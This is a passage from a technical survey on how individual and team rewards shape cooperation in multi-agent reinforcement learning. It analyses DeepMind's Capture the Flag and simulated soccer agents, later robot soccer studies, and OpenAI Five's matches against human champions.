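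| Tagging a player without a flag | 1 | not an event | 0 (if the agent is the target) |

No single mixing weight τ fits all of these points. In a team of two, a teammate's reward counts τ/(2 − τ) times as much as an agent's own. This ratio is 5/6 for captures, so τ is about 0.91, but it is zero for picking up and returning flags, so there τ is 0.

An agent earned nearly as much when a teammate captured the flag (5 points) as when it captured the flag itself (6 points). But it discounted future reward so steeply that the 1 point for picking up the flag gave it a strong reason to take the flag itself. Suppose two teammates reach the opponents' flag together, and either could carry it home in ten seconds, or 150 steps. With γ at 0.99, a reward 150 steps away is worth 22% of its full value. An agent that takes the flag expects 1 + 0.22 × 6, or about 2.3. If it leaves the flag to its teammate,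 it expects 0.22 × 5, or about 1.1. Even if the teammate were certain to get home, the agent would do better to take the flag itself as long as its own chance of getting home was above about 8%.

The fixed points also reward defenders for delaying tags. An agent that tags an opponent just before the opponent reaches the flag earns 1 point. If it waits until the opponent has picked up the flag, it earns 2 for the tag and 1 for returning the flag. Agents lose no points when the enemy captures a flag, whereas OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's reward. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report whether agents trained on these points delayed their tags.

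The agents with evolved rewards started from different tables. Events in the first two columns began as rewards and events in the last column as penalties. All had the same basic size, multiplied by a random number between 0.1 and 10. If each agent drew one number for its whole table, a teammate's pick-up and capture began with the same weight as its own. An agent with such a table has no reason to grab a flag that its teammate is more likely to bring home. If each event had its own random number, some agents began more selfish than others, and selection could act on that variation from the start. Under either reading, an agent was rewarded for its own tags but not for its teammate's.

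### From a team's result to an individual rating

To decide which agents should copy others, DeepMind needed a rating for each agent, but only teams win matches. The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) notes that standard Elo ratings do not account for cooperation. Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings and applied the usual Elo formula to the totals. For example, if agents rated 1,200 and 1,000 play two agents rated 1,050 each, the totals are 2,200 and 2,100, and the 100-point lead gives the first team a 64% chance of winning.

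The ratings are the numbers that make the observed results most likely. As a result, the predicted number of wins over all of an agent's games equals the number its teams actually won, with a draw counting as half a win. An agent's rating therefore measures how much its presence helped its teams on average, given who else was playing.

Population-based training then used the ratings to predict the result of a match between two teams of clones. If one agent is rated 1,200 and another 1,000, two copies of the first total 2,400 and two copies of the second total 2,000, which gives the first team a predicted 91% chance of winning. No such match took place, since the system drew four different agents for every training game. An agent could, however, play alongside one that had recently copied it.

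Selection by individual rating gives an agent no advantage for taking a flag that its teammate would have carried home anyway. The agent's own learned reward may rise, but the match ends the same way, and the result affects both teammates' ratings equally. If taking flags makes the team win less often, it lowers the agent's rating, because the habit affects every match the agent plays but only occasional matches for each of its partners. Free riding lowers an agent's rating too, since an agent that hangs back will win less often than the others over hundreds of games with different partners.

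But this protection is indirect, because an agent still learns whatever behaviour its reward table favours during its lifetime. Selection can only replace the agent afterwards, and only if the behaviour reduces its wins enough to affect its rating.

### A toy example with attackers and defenders

Adding ratings together doesn't account for complementary skills. Suppose every agent is either an attacker or a defender. In this invented example, two attackers win 50% of their games against a fixed set of opponents, two defenders win 30%, and one of each wins 70%.

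With random partners, an agent's win rate depends on how common each type is. If a proportion x of the population are attackers, an attacker wins 0.5x + 0.7(1 − x) of its games and a defender wins 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x):

| Attackers in the population | Attacker's win rate | Defender's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 67% | 57% | 57% |
| 90% | 52% | 66% |
| Nearly 100% | 50% | 70% |

The two rates are equal when two thirds of the population are attackers. Defenders win more often and spread when attackers exceed that share, and attackers do when they fall below it, so both types persist.

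Playing actual matches with clone teams would eliminate defenders. Two attackers do better than two defenders against the same opponents, so defenders would always lose the comparison. The population would end up with only attackers and win 50% of its games instead of 57%.

DeepMind's method predicts the results of matches between teams of clones but takes its ratings from mixed teams, so it behaves like random pairing. Suppose a population has one defender and the rest are attackers. The defender always plays with an attacker, and if it wins 70% of its games, its rating is about 147 points above theirs. The method doubles that lead and predicts that two defenders would beat two attackers 84% of the time, when the attackers would actually be the favourites. The wrong prediction still leads to a good decision, because the attackers copy the defender and the population needs more defenders.

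The additive rating can't represent why the defender is valuable, though, because it always places a mixed team halfway in strength between a team of two attackers and a team of two defenders. Given the true results for those two teams, it would predict that a mixed team wins about 40% of the time, not 70%. It also gives no basis for pairing attackers with defenders. If two thirds of the players are attackers and partners are chosen at random, five teams in nine have two players of the same type.

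A third type of agent would do better than both by defending alongside an attacker and attacking alongside a defender. It would win 70% of its games with either partner, so selection by average contribution would strongly favour it. DeepMind's arrangement therefore encourages players that adapt to their partner more than it encourages specialists that always play one role, provided that learning can produce adaptive players.

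### When an agent copies another

How long different types survive also depends on how readily agents copy each other, and the published rule for copying is unclear. Jaderberg and colleagues write that each agent was periodically compared with another and the losing agent copied the better one if "the estimated win probability of an agent" was less than 70%. The 2019 article gives no threshold.

Read literally, the rule would make agents copy each other almost constantly. Two equal agents each have a 50% chance of winning, which is below 70%, so one would copy the other although neither is better. Yet if the stronger agent had a 75% chance, that comparison would lead to no copying. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* paraphrases the rule as applying when an agent can't beat another, for example at a 70% win rate, but this doesn't resolve the problem.

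A more sensible rule would have the weaker agent copy the stronger one when the stronger would win at least 70% of the time. If each team consists of clones of one agent, this requires a team lead of about 147 rating points, or 74 per agent. In an ordinary game between otherwise equal players, one agent with a 74-point advantage raises its team's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%.

The choice of rule affects diversity. In the toy example, under the sensible rule, no agent would copy the other type as long as attackers made up between about half and five sixths of the population. Under the literal rule, copying would continue even between equally good agents, and chance alone could eliminate a type from a population of only 30. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse among the limitations of their method, but they don't attribute it to this threshold.

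### What each ablation changed

Jaderberg and colleagues compared five versions of the agent, in one series of runs on indoor maps and another on outdoor maps. Each version in the table adds something to the one above it. The last column comes from a separate test called two-player fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents:

| Version | Reward | Partners and opponents in training | Flags per fetch match |
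|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, result only | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Copies of itself | not reported |
| Self-play, fixed points | Quake points | Copies of itself | 9 |
| Population, fixed points | Quake points | 30 agents | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | Evolved table | 30 agents | 23 |
| Full agent | Evolved table | 30 agents | 37 |

The full agent, which DeepMind called For The Win, also had a different network, in which one part updated at every step and another only every 5 to 20 steps. This helped the agent remember the map and carry out longer sequences of actions.

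The agents that learned from the result alone stayed near the level of random play, at an Elo rating of about 500. This run used self-play, so it also had no selection between agents. A population trained on the same reward and selected by results might have done slightly better.

The self-play agents with fixed points improved, then levelled off below strong human players, whose rating DeepMind took from the best fifth of participants in a 40-person tournament. The full agents passed the average human after about 100,000 games and the strong humans after about 180,000, and finished with a rating of nearly 1,600. At that stage, they differed from the self-play agents in using a population, evolved rewards and a different network.

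Introducing the population changed several things at once. Agents met partners and opponents with different habits, weaker agents copied stronger ones, and settings such as the learning rate changed automatically during training. Any of these changes could explain the improvement from 9 flags to 14.

The step from fixed to evolved rewards is the most relevant one here because it did not change the network or the population. But it both allowed the reward tables to evolve and gave them different starting values, with penalties for enemy captures and rewards for a teammate's pick-ups and returns. Better starting values could therefore account for some or all of the gain. A run with the new starting values held fixed would have separated their effect from that of evolution.

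None of the runs varied only the weights on a teammate's events. DeepMind could have set those three weights to zero and let the other ten evolve, or tied each of them to the agent's own weight for the same act. The first run would show how well selection works when agents are rewarded only for what they and their opponents do. The second would show whether it helps to let evolution weight a teammate's success differently from the agent's own. The Capture the Flag experiments therefore support evolving the reward as a whole, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from rewarding agents for what their teammates do.

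Jaderberg and colleagues show how three of the 13 weights changed over training: those for picking up the opponents' flag, tagging an opponent and an enemy capture. None of these concerns a teammate, so they don't show whether evolution had raised or lowered the weights on teammates' events by the end of training, which might have offered a clue.

The 30 agents are also not 30 independent repetitions of the experiment, because they played with each other and copied each other's networks and rewards. A weight that all of them share at the end may come from a single ancestor.

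### Fetching flags without opponents

Two-player fetch comes closest to a direct test of teamwork. Two copies of one agent collect as many flags as they can, with no opposition, on an indoor map they have not seen before. Only two versions of the agent were trained specifically for this task, and the rest had never practised it. DeepMind ran 10,000 matches.

The population took the score from 9 flags to 14, evolved rewards took it to 23, and the new network took it to 37. Each addition raised the score by roughly 60%, so by this measure the evolved rewards mattered about as much as either of the other changes. Quake's scripted bots, which have full access to the map and the game state, collected 14.

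Jaderberg and colleagues describe fetch as a measure of how well agents cooperate while navigating, and report that the full agent learned a coordination strategy that the simpler versions lacked. The strategy probably included waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, a habit they observed only in agents with the two-speed network. While one player carries a flag home, the other can already be in position to take the next one, whereas two players who run back and forth together waste half their trips.

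But a pair would also collect more flags if each player got faster at navigating the maze. Balch's trial with real foraging robots checked for this by comparing a pair with a single robot. DeepMind reports no fetch scores for agents playing alone. If a pair of full agents collected more than twice as many flags as one playing alone, better navigation could not be the whole reason.

The agents trained specially for fetch received a reward of 1 for picking up or capturing a flag and no other reward. The version with the simpler network collected 30 flags and the version with the full network collected 44, each more than its counterpart trained on Capture the Flag. So a very simple reward was enough for this task when agents could practise it. It is unclear from the description whether the reward covered only an agent's own flags. If it did, the result would agree with Balch's foraging experiments.

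Fetch also leaves out defense. It has no opponents, so an evolved penalty for enemy captures can't help directly. The gain from 14 flags to 23 must have come from other differences in what the agents had learned, such as how they handled flags or shared the map with a partner.

### From following a teammate to defending the base

To see how play changed during training, Jaderberg and colleagues cut games into two-second pieces. They described each step of a piece with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent could see its teammate and which room it was in. A neural network compressed these descriptions, and a statistical model sorted them into 32 groups of similar behaviour. The researchers then looked at what the agents were doing in each group, and they applied the same method to human players.

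Waiting in the opponents' base appeared early in training. Following a teammate became very common midway through and then mostly vanished. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

An agent that follows a teammate carrying the flag can pick it up if an opponent tags the carrier, but following also leaves the home base empty. The 2019 article explains that agents followed teammates less as they learned to cooperate "in a more complementary manner". This explanation is plausible, and the change resembles the way people learn team sports. Human players behaved most like agents that had trained for 200,000 games, a little before the midpoint of training.

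The agents' internal states suggest what information they could use to coordinate. Jaderberg and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read facts about the game from the network's activity. Facts about the agent's own base and the flags became readable before facts about tagging and the teammate's situation. By the end of training, a single artificial neuron was active only when the teammate held the flag. An agent with such a neuron has the information it needs to respond to its teammate's run, but this doesn't prove that the agent's choices depended on the neuron.

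The reward table changed over the same period. The large early reward for picking up the opponents' flag later shrank, and the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for enemy captures both doubled. Base defence returned as that penalty grew, and the obvious interpretation is that defending won matches, so evolution selected rewards that encouraged it.

At least two other explanations fit. As the population improved, agents met opponents that captured flags more often, so defending would have become more worthwhile even if the penalty had stayed the same. Weights can also drift by chance. Four upward steps of 20% are enough to double a weight, and if an agent's line of ancestors copied as often as the 1,000-game wait allowed, each weight would have changed about 22 times, which could easily double or halve it. A weight can also spread without being useful itself, because agents copy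 it along with a good network. Freezing the penalty halfway through training and checking whether base defence still returned would test the first interpretation directly.

The frequencies come from 1,000 games in which two copies of the same agent played two scripted bots. They show the share of time agents spent on each behaviour, so an increase in defending does not show that one player became the defender. A pair with one permanent defender and a pair that takes turns would produce the same average. Because the two copies saw different parts of the map, they could do different jobs at any given moment despite having the same network, as in Amir and colleagues' experiments. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report whether one player kept the same job throughout a match, or whether some of the 30 agents specialized in defence while others attacked.

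## Simulated soccer: from chasing the ball to passing

DeepMind's soccer agents learned from four rewards, only one of them individual. Capture the Flag had 13, so the changing balance between individual and team reward is easier to follow in soccer. Liu and colleagues found that the weight of the individual reward fell during training while the players stopped crowding around the ball and began to make long passes. Their study documents both changes well, but it doesn't establish that the lower weight caused the players to pass more.

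### One individual reward and three team rewards

Each player's individual reward was the speed at which it ran towards the ball, or zero if it stood still or ran away. A second reward was the speed at which the ball moved towards the opponents' goal, no matter who had kicked it. Liu and colleagues describe this reward as individual too, but teammates always received the same raw amount, so it was a team reward. Both teammates were also rewarded when their team scored and penalised when it conceded.

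The reward for the ball's speed comes close to potential-based shaping. The ball's speed towards the goal adds up over time to the distance it has gained, so the team loses that reward if the ball rolls back. With the running reward, a player could run at the ball, back away without losing reward and run at it again, much like the learner that rode its bicycle in loops. The running reward also gave both teammates a reason to chase the ball at the same time, even when one of them already had it. A player that moved into open space to receive a pass had to give up running reward.

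### A separate horizon for each reward

Each agent learned to maximize the expected value of:

Σⱼ αⱼ Σₜ γⱼᵗ rⱼ(t)

Here αⱼ is the weight on reward j, γⱼ is the discount factor for that reward, and rⱼ(t) is the amount the agent earns at step t. Evolution adjusted every weight and discount factor.

The players made a decision every 0.05 seconds, so a discount factor γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 5 seconds and a γ of 0.999 gives 50 seconds, longer than a whole match. Agents need a long horizon to learn from goals, because a good pass may lead to a goal ten seconds later. The reward for running at the ball arrives at every step, so an agent can learn from it by looking only a second or two ahead. Counting that reward over a long horizon would mainly make the total harder to predict. Using a single discount factor for both rewards would therefore force a compromise between a long horizon and a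 short one.

The evolved values fit this reasoning. The horizons for scoring, conceding and the ball's speed grew longer during training, while the horizon for running shrank once the agents had learned to move. A shorter horizon also reduces a reward's influence. A constant reward of c per step has a discounted total of c/(1 − γ), so shortening its horizon from 5 seconds to 1 second cuts the total to a fifth, even if the weight α stays the same. The running reward's influence therefore fell by more than its weight did.

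Separate horizons sped up learning. Agents that had them took 15 billion steps to reach a given standard against a set of evaluation teams, while agents with one discount factor took 35 billion to reach the same standard. The agents with one discount factor eventually did better against those teams, but the agents with separate horizons had the highest Elo rating in a tournament among all the trained teams.

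### Selection among 32 agents

For each training match, the system drew four of the 32 agents at random, so no agent could rely on a particular partner. An agent copied another's network if their Elo ratings gave it less than a 47% chance of beating the other, which means it was more than about 21 points behind.

A lead of 21 points is a small difference in skill. A team's rating is the average of its members' ratings, so replacing one player with another rated 21 points higher raises the team's chance of winning from 50% to only about 51.5%. Selection could therefore act on selfish habits that lost a team very few matches, as long as the ratings were accurate. To keep the population diverse, Liu and colleagues made each agent process 2 billion steps of experience before it could first copy another, and at least 400 million more between later comparisons.

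When an agent copied a stronger one, it took the whole network, but each reward weight and discount factor had only a 50% chance of being copied. Each of these settings then had a 10% chance of changing at random. In Capture the Flag, a useless reward weight could spread just because it belonged to an agent with a good network. This could still happen in soccer, but less easily, because agents often copied the network without the weight.

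### From crowding to long passes

Copying began only after 2 billion steps, so the agents first learned under their initial weights. They quickly learned to run at the ball as fast as they could. Liu and colleagues measured how often two teammates were at least 5 metres apart, and this became less frequent as both players went for the ball. Later the players ran less directly at the ball and spread out again. Over the same period, the relative weight of the running reward fell quickly.

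The penalty for conceding fell towards zero early in training and rose again towards the end. Scoring and conceding matter equally to an Elo rating, so for a while selection favoured weights that did not match the objective, possibly because beginners can do little to stop the other team from scoring and the penalty mostly added noise to their training signal. It would have become informative once they could defend. The penalty for enemy captures in Capture the Flag also grew during training, though chance could have contributed to the pattern in both games.

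Liu and colleagues counted an interception whenever an opponent was the next to touch the ball. The overall rates of passes and interceptions stayed flat during training. Passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, while interceptions that long did not, and by the end the two were equally frequent. That is better than chance, because a player has one teammate and two opponents, so interceptions would be twice as common as passes if all three were equally likely to reach a long ball.

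Recordings of matches also showed players repeatedly crossing the ball from the sideline to a teammate in the centre, who often changed direction before the ball arrived.

### Does a player respond to its teammate?

A long pass can reach a teammate even if the kicker was only kicking the ball upfield. To find out whether players took their teammates into account, Liu and colleagues used a method they call counterfactual policy divergence. At each step of a match, they replaced one part of a player's observation, such as its teammate's position, with ten alternatives and measured how much the probabilities of the player's actions changed. If the changes were small, the player would have done much the same wherever its teammate had been.

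The measure of change was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. These agents sampled their actions from a bell curve centered on a preferred action. If the preferred action moves by Δ and the curve's width σ stays the same, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²).

The ball's position had the largest effect throughout, and that effect peaked early. The effects of the other players' positions stayed flat until about 5 billion steps and then grew, as the players began to spread out. A teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's, especially between 5 and 20 billion steps.

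Part of such an increase could be an artefact, because evolution reduced the bonus for acting randomly during training, which tends to narrow the bell curve. Halving the curve's standard deviation, σ, makes the divergence four times as large even if the preferred action moves by the same amount. But a narrower curve would also have raised the figure for the ball, which had already peaked. The growing influence of teammates is therefore probably real.

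Liu and colleagues could use the method only on agents without memory, because a changed observation wouldn't fit an agent's memory of the match. The method also measures only whether a player's actions depend on its teammate, not whether the two cooperate. The actions of a player that raced its teammate to every loose ball would also depend on the teammate's position.

### A test for passing

The passing probe is more direct because it sets up a situation in which passing should help. One player has the ball, both opponents stand in front of it in the centre, and a teammate waits on the left or the right. Liu and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each side with the same agent at two stages of training, and counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds:

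| Steps of training | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | right | 56 | 27 |

Across both sides, passes rose from 14% of these events to 72%. The numbers in the table are counts of events, not percentages of episodes, since the second row adds up to 121. One episode can contain several events, and in one recorded episode the two players passed the ball back and forth.

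At 5 billion steps, the player always tried to dribble, wherever its teammate stood, so the 31 passes to the right were probably accidents in which the ball ran loose on the teammate's side. At 80 billion steps, the player passed often to both sides, so it must have adjusted its kick to its teammate's position. This is the best evidence of coordination in the study, although it comes from one agent in one situation.

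### Did the changing reward cause the passing?

The weight on running fell while players learned to pass, but the players also became better at kicking, which long passes require. Their opponents improved too, so dribbling into two defenders would have worked less often. Better kicking and stronger opponents could each have made passing more worthwhile even under the original reward.

Two further runs, which Liu and colleagues do not report, would help to separate the causes. One would keep the reward weights at their initial values for all 80 billion steps. If the players still learned to pass, changing the weights would be unnecessary. The other would train new agents with the final reward weights from the start. If they learned just as well, the early emphasis on running would also have been unnecessary. The reported comparisons show that evolution quickly improved the population and that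 the two speed rewards made early learning much easier, but they do not show what the shift in weights contributed.

The researchers repeated one experiment with three random seeds to see which settings evolved in the same way each time. They expected important settings to evolve consistently and unimportant ones to drift with whatever agents happened to survive. They single out two settings that were consistent, the learning rate of the network that predicts future reward and the bonus for random actions. Neither is a reward weight, and three runs are few for distinguishing a trend from drift.

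The strength of these teams is also hard to measure exactly because their rankings were non-transitive. Liu and colleagues picked evaluation teams by Nash averaging, which finds the mixture of teams that no other team can beat on average. Adding near-copies of a team can distort Elo ratings but doesn't affect this mixture. Three of ten earlier teams, A, B and C, received weight. A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. By Elo, B was the best of the ten and A only fifth, and B's 68-point lead implied that B should beat A about 60% of the time. An improvement in one rating may therefore mean that a team has become good against particular opponents.

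### Humanoid players

Two years later, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, replaced the spheres with humanoids that had 56 controllable joint movements. Such a player has to learn to stand before it can learn to pass, so they divided training into three stages:

1. In the first stage, networks learned to imitate 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion-capture recordings of people playing football. The researchers compressed the results into a motor module, which turns a short list of numbers into realistic movement.
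2. In the second, separate agents practised four drills alone: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a target.
3. In the third, populations of 16 agents played full matches of two against two. Their networks started with random weights, and a penalty for straying too far from the drill behaviours steered them towards useful skills.

The last stage took six weeks and 80 billion steps. Liu and colleagues repeated the whole experiment three times, sharing only the motor module between the runs.

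The match rewards were the same four as in 2019, except that only the teammate closest to the ball now received the running reward, much as Balch's individual reward went only to the robot nearest the ball. The second player no longer gained anything by running after its teammate unless it could overtake, so it could move into space without losing any reward.

Each team now consisted of two copies of one agent. In Capture the Flag, DeepMind had only estimated the strength of such teams, but here they played real matches. An agent that took the ball from its teammate took it from a copy of itself, and any loss counted fully against its own fitness. Fitness was an agent's expected result against the Nash mixture of the population, and the least fit agent copied a randomly chosen agent.

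### Dividing the work

For the humanoids, Liu and colleagues defined a measure of the division of labour:

1 − (share of time both teammates are near the ball) / (share of time at least one is)

The measure is how often only one player is near the ball (within 2 metres), as a share of the time that at least one is. For example, if at least one player is near the ball 50% of the time and both are near it 7.5% of the time, the measure is 0.85. It fell during the first day of training, as the players learned to run and both went for the ball, then rose to more than 0.85 by the end.

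The early fall shows that giving the running reward only to the closest player didn't prevent crowding. Perhaps the players were competing to be the closest. Both teammates also had a reason to move the ball towards the goal, which was easiest when they were near the ball.

A high value alone doesn't prove teamwork. A team also scores well if one player chases the ball while the other lies on the ground. The other measures make that explanation unlikely:

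| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the ball's position on a player's actions, relative to the teammate's position | 40 times as large | under 5 times as large |
| The same, relative to an opponent's position | 700 times as large | about 10 times as large |
| Share of passes longer than 10 metres | under 20% | about 40% |
| Probe score for kicking towards the teammate's side | below 50% | 60% |
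| Correlation between predicted scoring and the ball travelling to the teammate's side | negative | 0.2 to 0.4 |

By the end of training, passes of at least 5 metres made up 6% of all touches. Liu and colleagues also measured off-ball scoring opportunity, a statistic from the analysis of human football. For a player without the ball, it multiplies the chance that the ball goes to a given spot, the chance that the player controls it there and the chance of scoring from there. This statistic rose considerably, although no reward depended on it, so players without the ball increasingly moved to places where a pass would be useful.

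The probe result is more modest than the one from 2019. A kick forward to the teammate's side scored 1, a kick forward to the other side scored 0, and anything else scored ½. A score of 60% is only 10 points better than chance. If half the episodes scored ½, for example, then in the rest 70% of the forward kicks went to the correct side. The passer was deep in its own half, and the humanoids were much harder to control than the spheres, so they may have recognized the right pass more often than they managed to make it.

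None of these measures shows role specialization. The two players ran the same network and received no information about which player they were, so whichever was closer to the ball went to it. Neither player was a defender or an attacker. They divided the work according to the ball's position, which suits a small team.

Whether simulated soccer players gain from behaving differently from each other depends on how the reward combines their performance. Amir and colleagues tested this with two learning agents that had two jobs, covering the ball and covering an opponent. In one version, each job's score depended on the agent that covered it better, and the team's score depended on the job that was covered less well. Teams whose members could behave differently then scored 1.76 ± 0.72 more than uniform teams. When each job's score depended on the agent that covered it worse, the difference was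 −0.08 ± 0.73.

### When rewards for teamwork did not help

In the humanoid study, Liu and colleagues ran a test that the 2019 study lacks. They trained three additional populations with each alternative version of the reward and compared them with the standard agents.

In one version, the researchers removed the running reward and the reward for the ball's speed, leaving only the team rewards for scoring and conceding. These players learned to score but moved slowly and could not get up after a fall. The drill behaviours still guided their learning, but the players needed more frequent reward to learn to move well. The comparison doesn't show how much of this frequent reward had to be individual, because the researchers removed both speed rewards together.

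Another version added two rewards for teamwork, one to a player for kicking the ball towards its teammate and one to the team for being closest to as much of the pitch as possible. These players did reasonably well but generally worse than the standard agents. They behaved about the same on most measures, but the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly.

Agents get the same reward for kicking towards a teammate whether or not the pass is useful, so this reward can compete with the reward for attacking. Liu and colleagues also suspect that a population of 16 was too small to find good weights for six rewards. A larger population might have reduced the new rewards to a harmless level. Still, the agents learned to pass without a reward for passing, and adding one did not improve their team.

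Individual reward also remained important after players had learned to coordinate. Each agent predicted its future reward separately for each of the four kinds of reward. In a sequence that Liu and colleagues analysed, the running reward made up most of the predicted total. The reward for the ball's speed became significant when the player kicked the ball upfield, and the reward for scoring did so just before a shot. However, the size of a predicted reward doesn't determine what a player does. If a player expects the same running reward whether it passes or dribbles, that reward doesn't affect its choice.

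### Learning the game from a curriculum

DeepMind's method requires an enormous amount of play. Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021), in *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, taught agents the 2019 game in under 40 million steps by making it harder in stages. An agent first learned to score on an empty pitch, then played against a fixed copy of the agent from that stage, and finally joined a teammate against two fixed agents from the one-against-one stage. To speed up learning, the agents also trained on their opponents' experience.

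Rewards were mostly individual until a team scored. A player gained reward for getting closer to the ball and lost the same amount for moving away, so running back and forth earned nothing. The first time it came within kicking distance, it received a bonus worth a tenth of the reward for a goal. From then on, it was rewarded when the ball moved towards the opponents' goal. When a team scored, both its players received a large reward and both opponents received an equal penalty.

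This gives each player a reason to reach the ball once, even if its teammate already has it. After that, it has little incentive to stay close. Distances are fractions of the pitch's diagonal, so running from one corner to the other lowers a player's reward by at most 1. A goal is worth a tenth of the maximum number of steps, so it would be worth 90 in a 900-step match.

Samtani and colleagues estimate that they needed a thousand times fewer interactions than DeepMind. This exaggerates the difference, because the 2019 figures count the steps of stored experience each agent processed, including repeats. Liu and colleagues note that the agents actually played far fewer steps. The tasks also differed, since the curriculum agents could not jump and their final opponents had never learned to play with a teammate. Beating such a pair takes less coordination than beating a team that passes and defends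 together.

### Limiting the reward for chasing

Later researchers mostly kept some reward for approaching the ball but limited who received it or for how long. *MARLadona* (Li, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) did both. Players received this reward only while nobody on their team had the ball. They also received a small individual reward for facing the ball and a team reward for the ball's speed towards the goal. All three rewards ended permanently when the agents first reached an average win rate of 75% against their training opponents.

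From then on, the only individual reward was a penalty of 1 for a collision, compared with a team reward of 100 for a goal. The change was similar to raising OpenAI's team spirit from a low value to nearly 1, except that it happened in one step, when the agents reached a preset level of skill. The change also removed a frequent team reward, so the agents had to learn from much rarer events.

The agents trained in teams of up to three, and team play appeared after about four hours on a single desktop computer. After 21 hours, they won 66.8% of their three-a-side matches against HELIOS, a hand-programmed team that had won six world championships in a simulation league of RoboCup, an annual robot soccer competition. HELIOS may have been at a disadvantage because it had to play in Li and colleagues' simulator instead of its own, even though they copied its movement and kicking as closely as they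 could. The result shows that good team play is possible without lasting individual reward. Testing whether removing the reward improved team play would require training the same agents with the reward left in place.

In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two attackers against one defender in simulation and then ran the trained agents on four-legged robots. As in the humanoid study, only the teammate closest to the ball received reward for approaching it. Scoring added 1,000 to the reward and conceding subtracted 1,000. Five times a second, each robot chose whether to walk, dribble, kick or stop, and in which direction.

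The attackers learned to pass or to run with the ball depending on what the defender did. Late in training, one blocked the defender's path while the other moved behind them and played the ball forward. Su and colleagues emphasize that they gave no explicit reward for coordination, but some of their rewards come close. A robot lost 3 points for being too close to any other robot, including its teammate, which helps explain why the attackers did not bunch up. Attackers also lost 5 points whenever an opponent was near the ball. If that penalty applied at every decision, 40 seconds of it would equal the penalty for conceding a goal, so keeping the defender away was valuable in itself.

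The attackers won 89.2% of their simulated games against a defender that always ran at the ball when play began from the starting positions used in training. They won 81.9% when the defender started elsewhere and 68.9% when the attackers did. The larger drop suggests that their teamwork depended partly on starting from familiar positions.

Other researchers reward teamwork more explicitly. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025), a study of three-a-side simulated soccer, gives every player a small reward for moving towards the ball, a larger team reward for moving the ball towards the goal, and another reward that depends on the player's average distance from its teammates. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments* (2025) uses a reward designed to encourage robots to pressure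 the ball and get into good shooting positions.

The designs differ mainly in how they discourage both teammates from chasing the same ball:

| Study | Who receives reward for approaching the ball | Reward or penalty that keeps teammates apart |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, spheres | every player, with an evolving weight | none |
| Liu and colleagues, humanoids | the closest teammate, with an evolving weight | none in the best version |
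| Samtani and colleagues | every player | none |
| Li and colleagues | every player while its team lacks the ball, until the agents win 75% of games | penalty for collisions |
| Su and colleagues | the closest teammate | penalty for being near any robot |
| *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* | every player | reward for distance from teammates |

Comparing the teams' results can't show which design is best, because the studies use different bodies, pitches, opponents and training methods. A useful experiment would train the same players with each of these approach rewards and measure crowding and wins.

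Agents can also learn their individual rewards. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) shows such rewards for four players during a counterattack in Google Research Football, a soccer video game built for research. The shooter, the dribbler and a supporting player received more than a player far from the action. When the dribbler passed, its learned reward dropped sharply, while the supporting player's stayed fairly high. The paper takes this as a sign that the rewards track each player's contribution. But a reward that falls after a pass could also discourage passing, unless the player expects the pass to bring enough reward later. One recorded attack isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

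### Learned movement and programmed tactics

Much of the 2026 research on humanoid soccer robots concerns single-player skills. In *SkillX*, Ye, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot to trap, dribble and shoot, and to combine these skills into longer sequences. The network in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) receives the ball's position and speed, the state of the robot's own body and a command. It receives no information about teammates, so it can carry out a pass but has no basis for deciding when to make one.

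In complete teams, programmers may still supply the tactics. *B-Human '26* (2026) describes a RoboCup team whose robots learned to walk, kick and stand up through reinforcement learning. A separate module, partly set by configuration files, coordinates the players, and its design resembles systems used in other RoboCup leagues more than 20 years ago. Such a team has no need to mix individual and team reward, because no player learns when to pass.

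Su and colleagues give some reasons why learned teamwork is harder to extend to larger teams of real robots. The training needed and the communication between players both rise sharply with the number of players. More robots also block one another's view of the ball more often and make collisions more dangerous.

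## Matches with and against people

OpenAI tested its Dota 2 agents, and DeepMind its Capture the Flag agents, in matches with and against people. These matches show how well the agents cope with players unlike those they trained with, but neither company had the same people play with agents trained on different rewards. A later study of another game made that comparison.

### OpenAI Five against champions and the public

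On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. An earlier version had lost its matches at The International, the annual world championship, in August 2018. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times as much training. But OpenAI had also enlarged the network and added items by April, and may have raised the mixing weight, so comparing the two events doesn't show what the reward contributed.

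OpenAI's agents may have gained part of their advantage over OG before play began. Teams take turns choosing heroes, and OpenAI chose its own using the network's predicted chance of winning for every possible line-up. In the first game, the predicted chance rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice. The agents had practised for months with the limited set of heroes allowed in these games, whereas OG normally chose from the full set.

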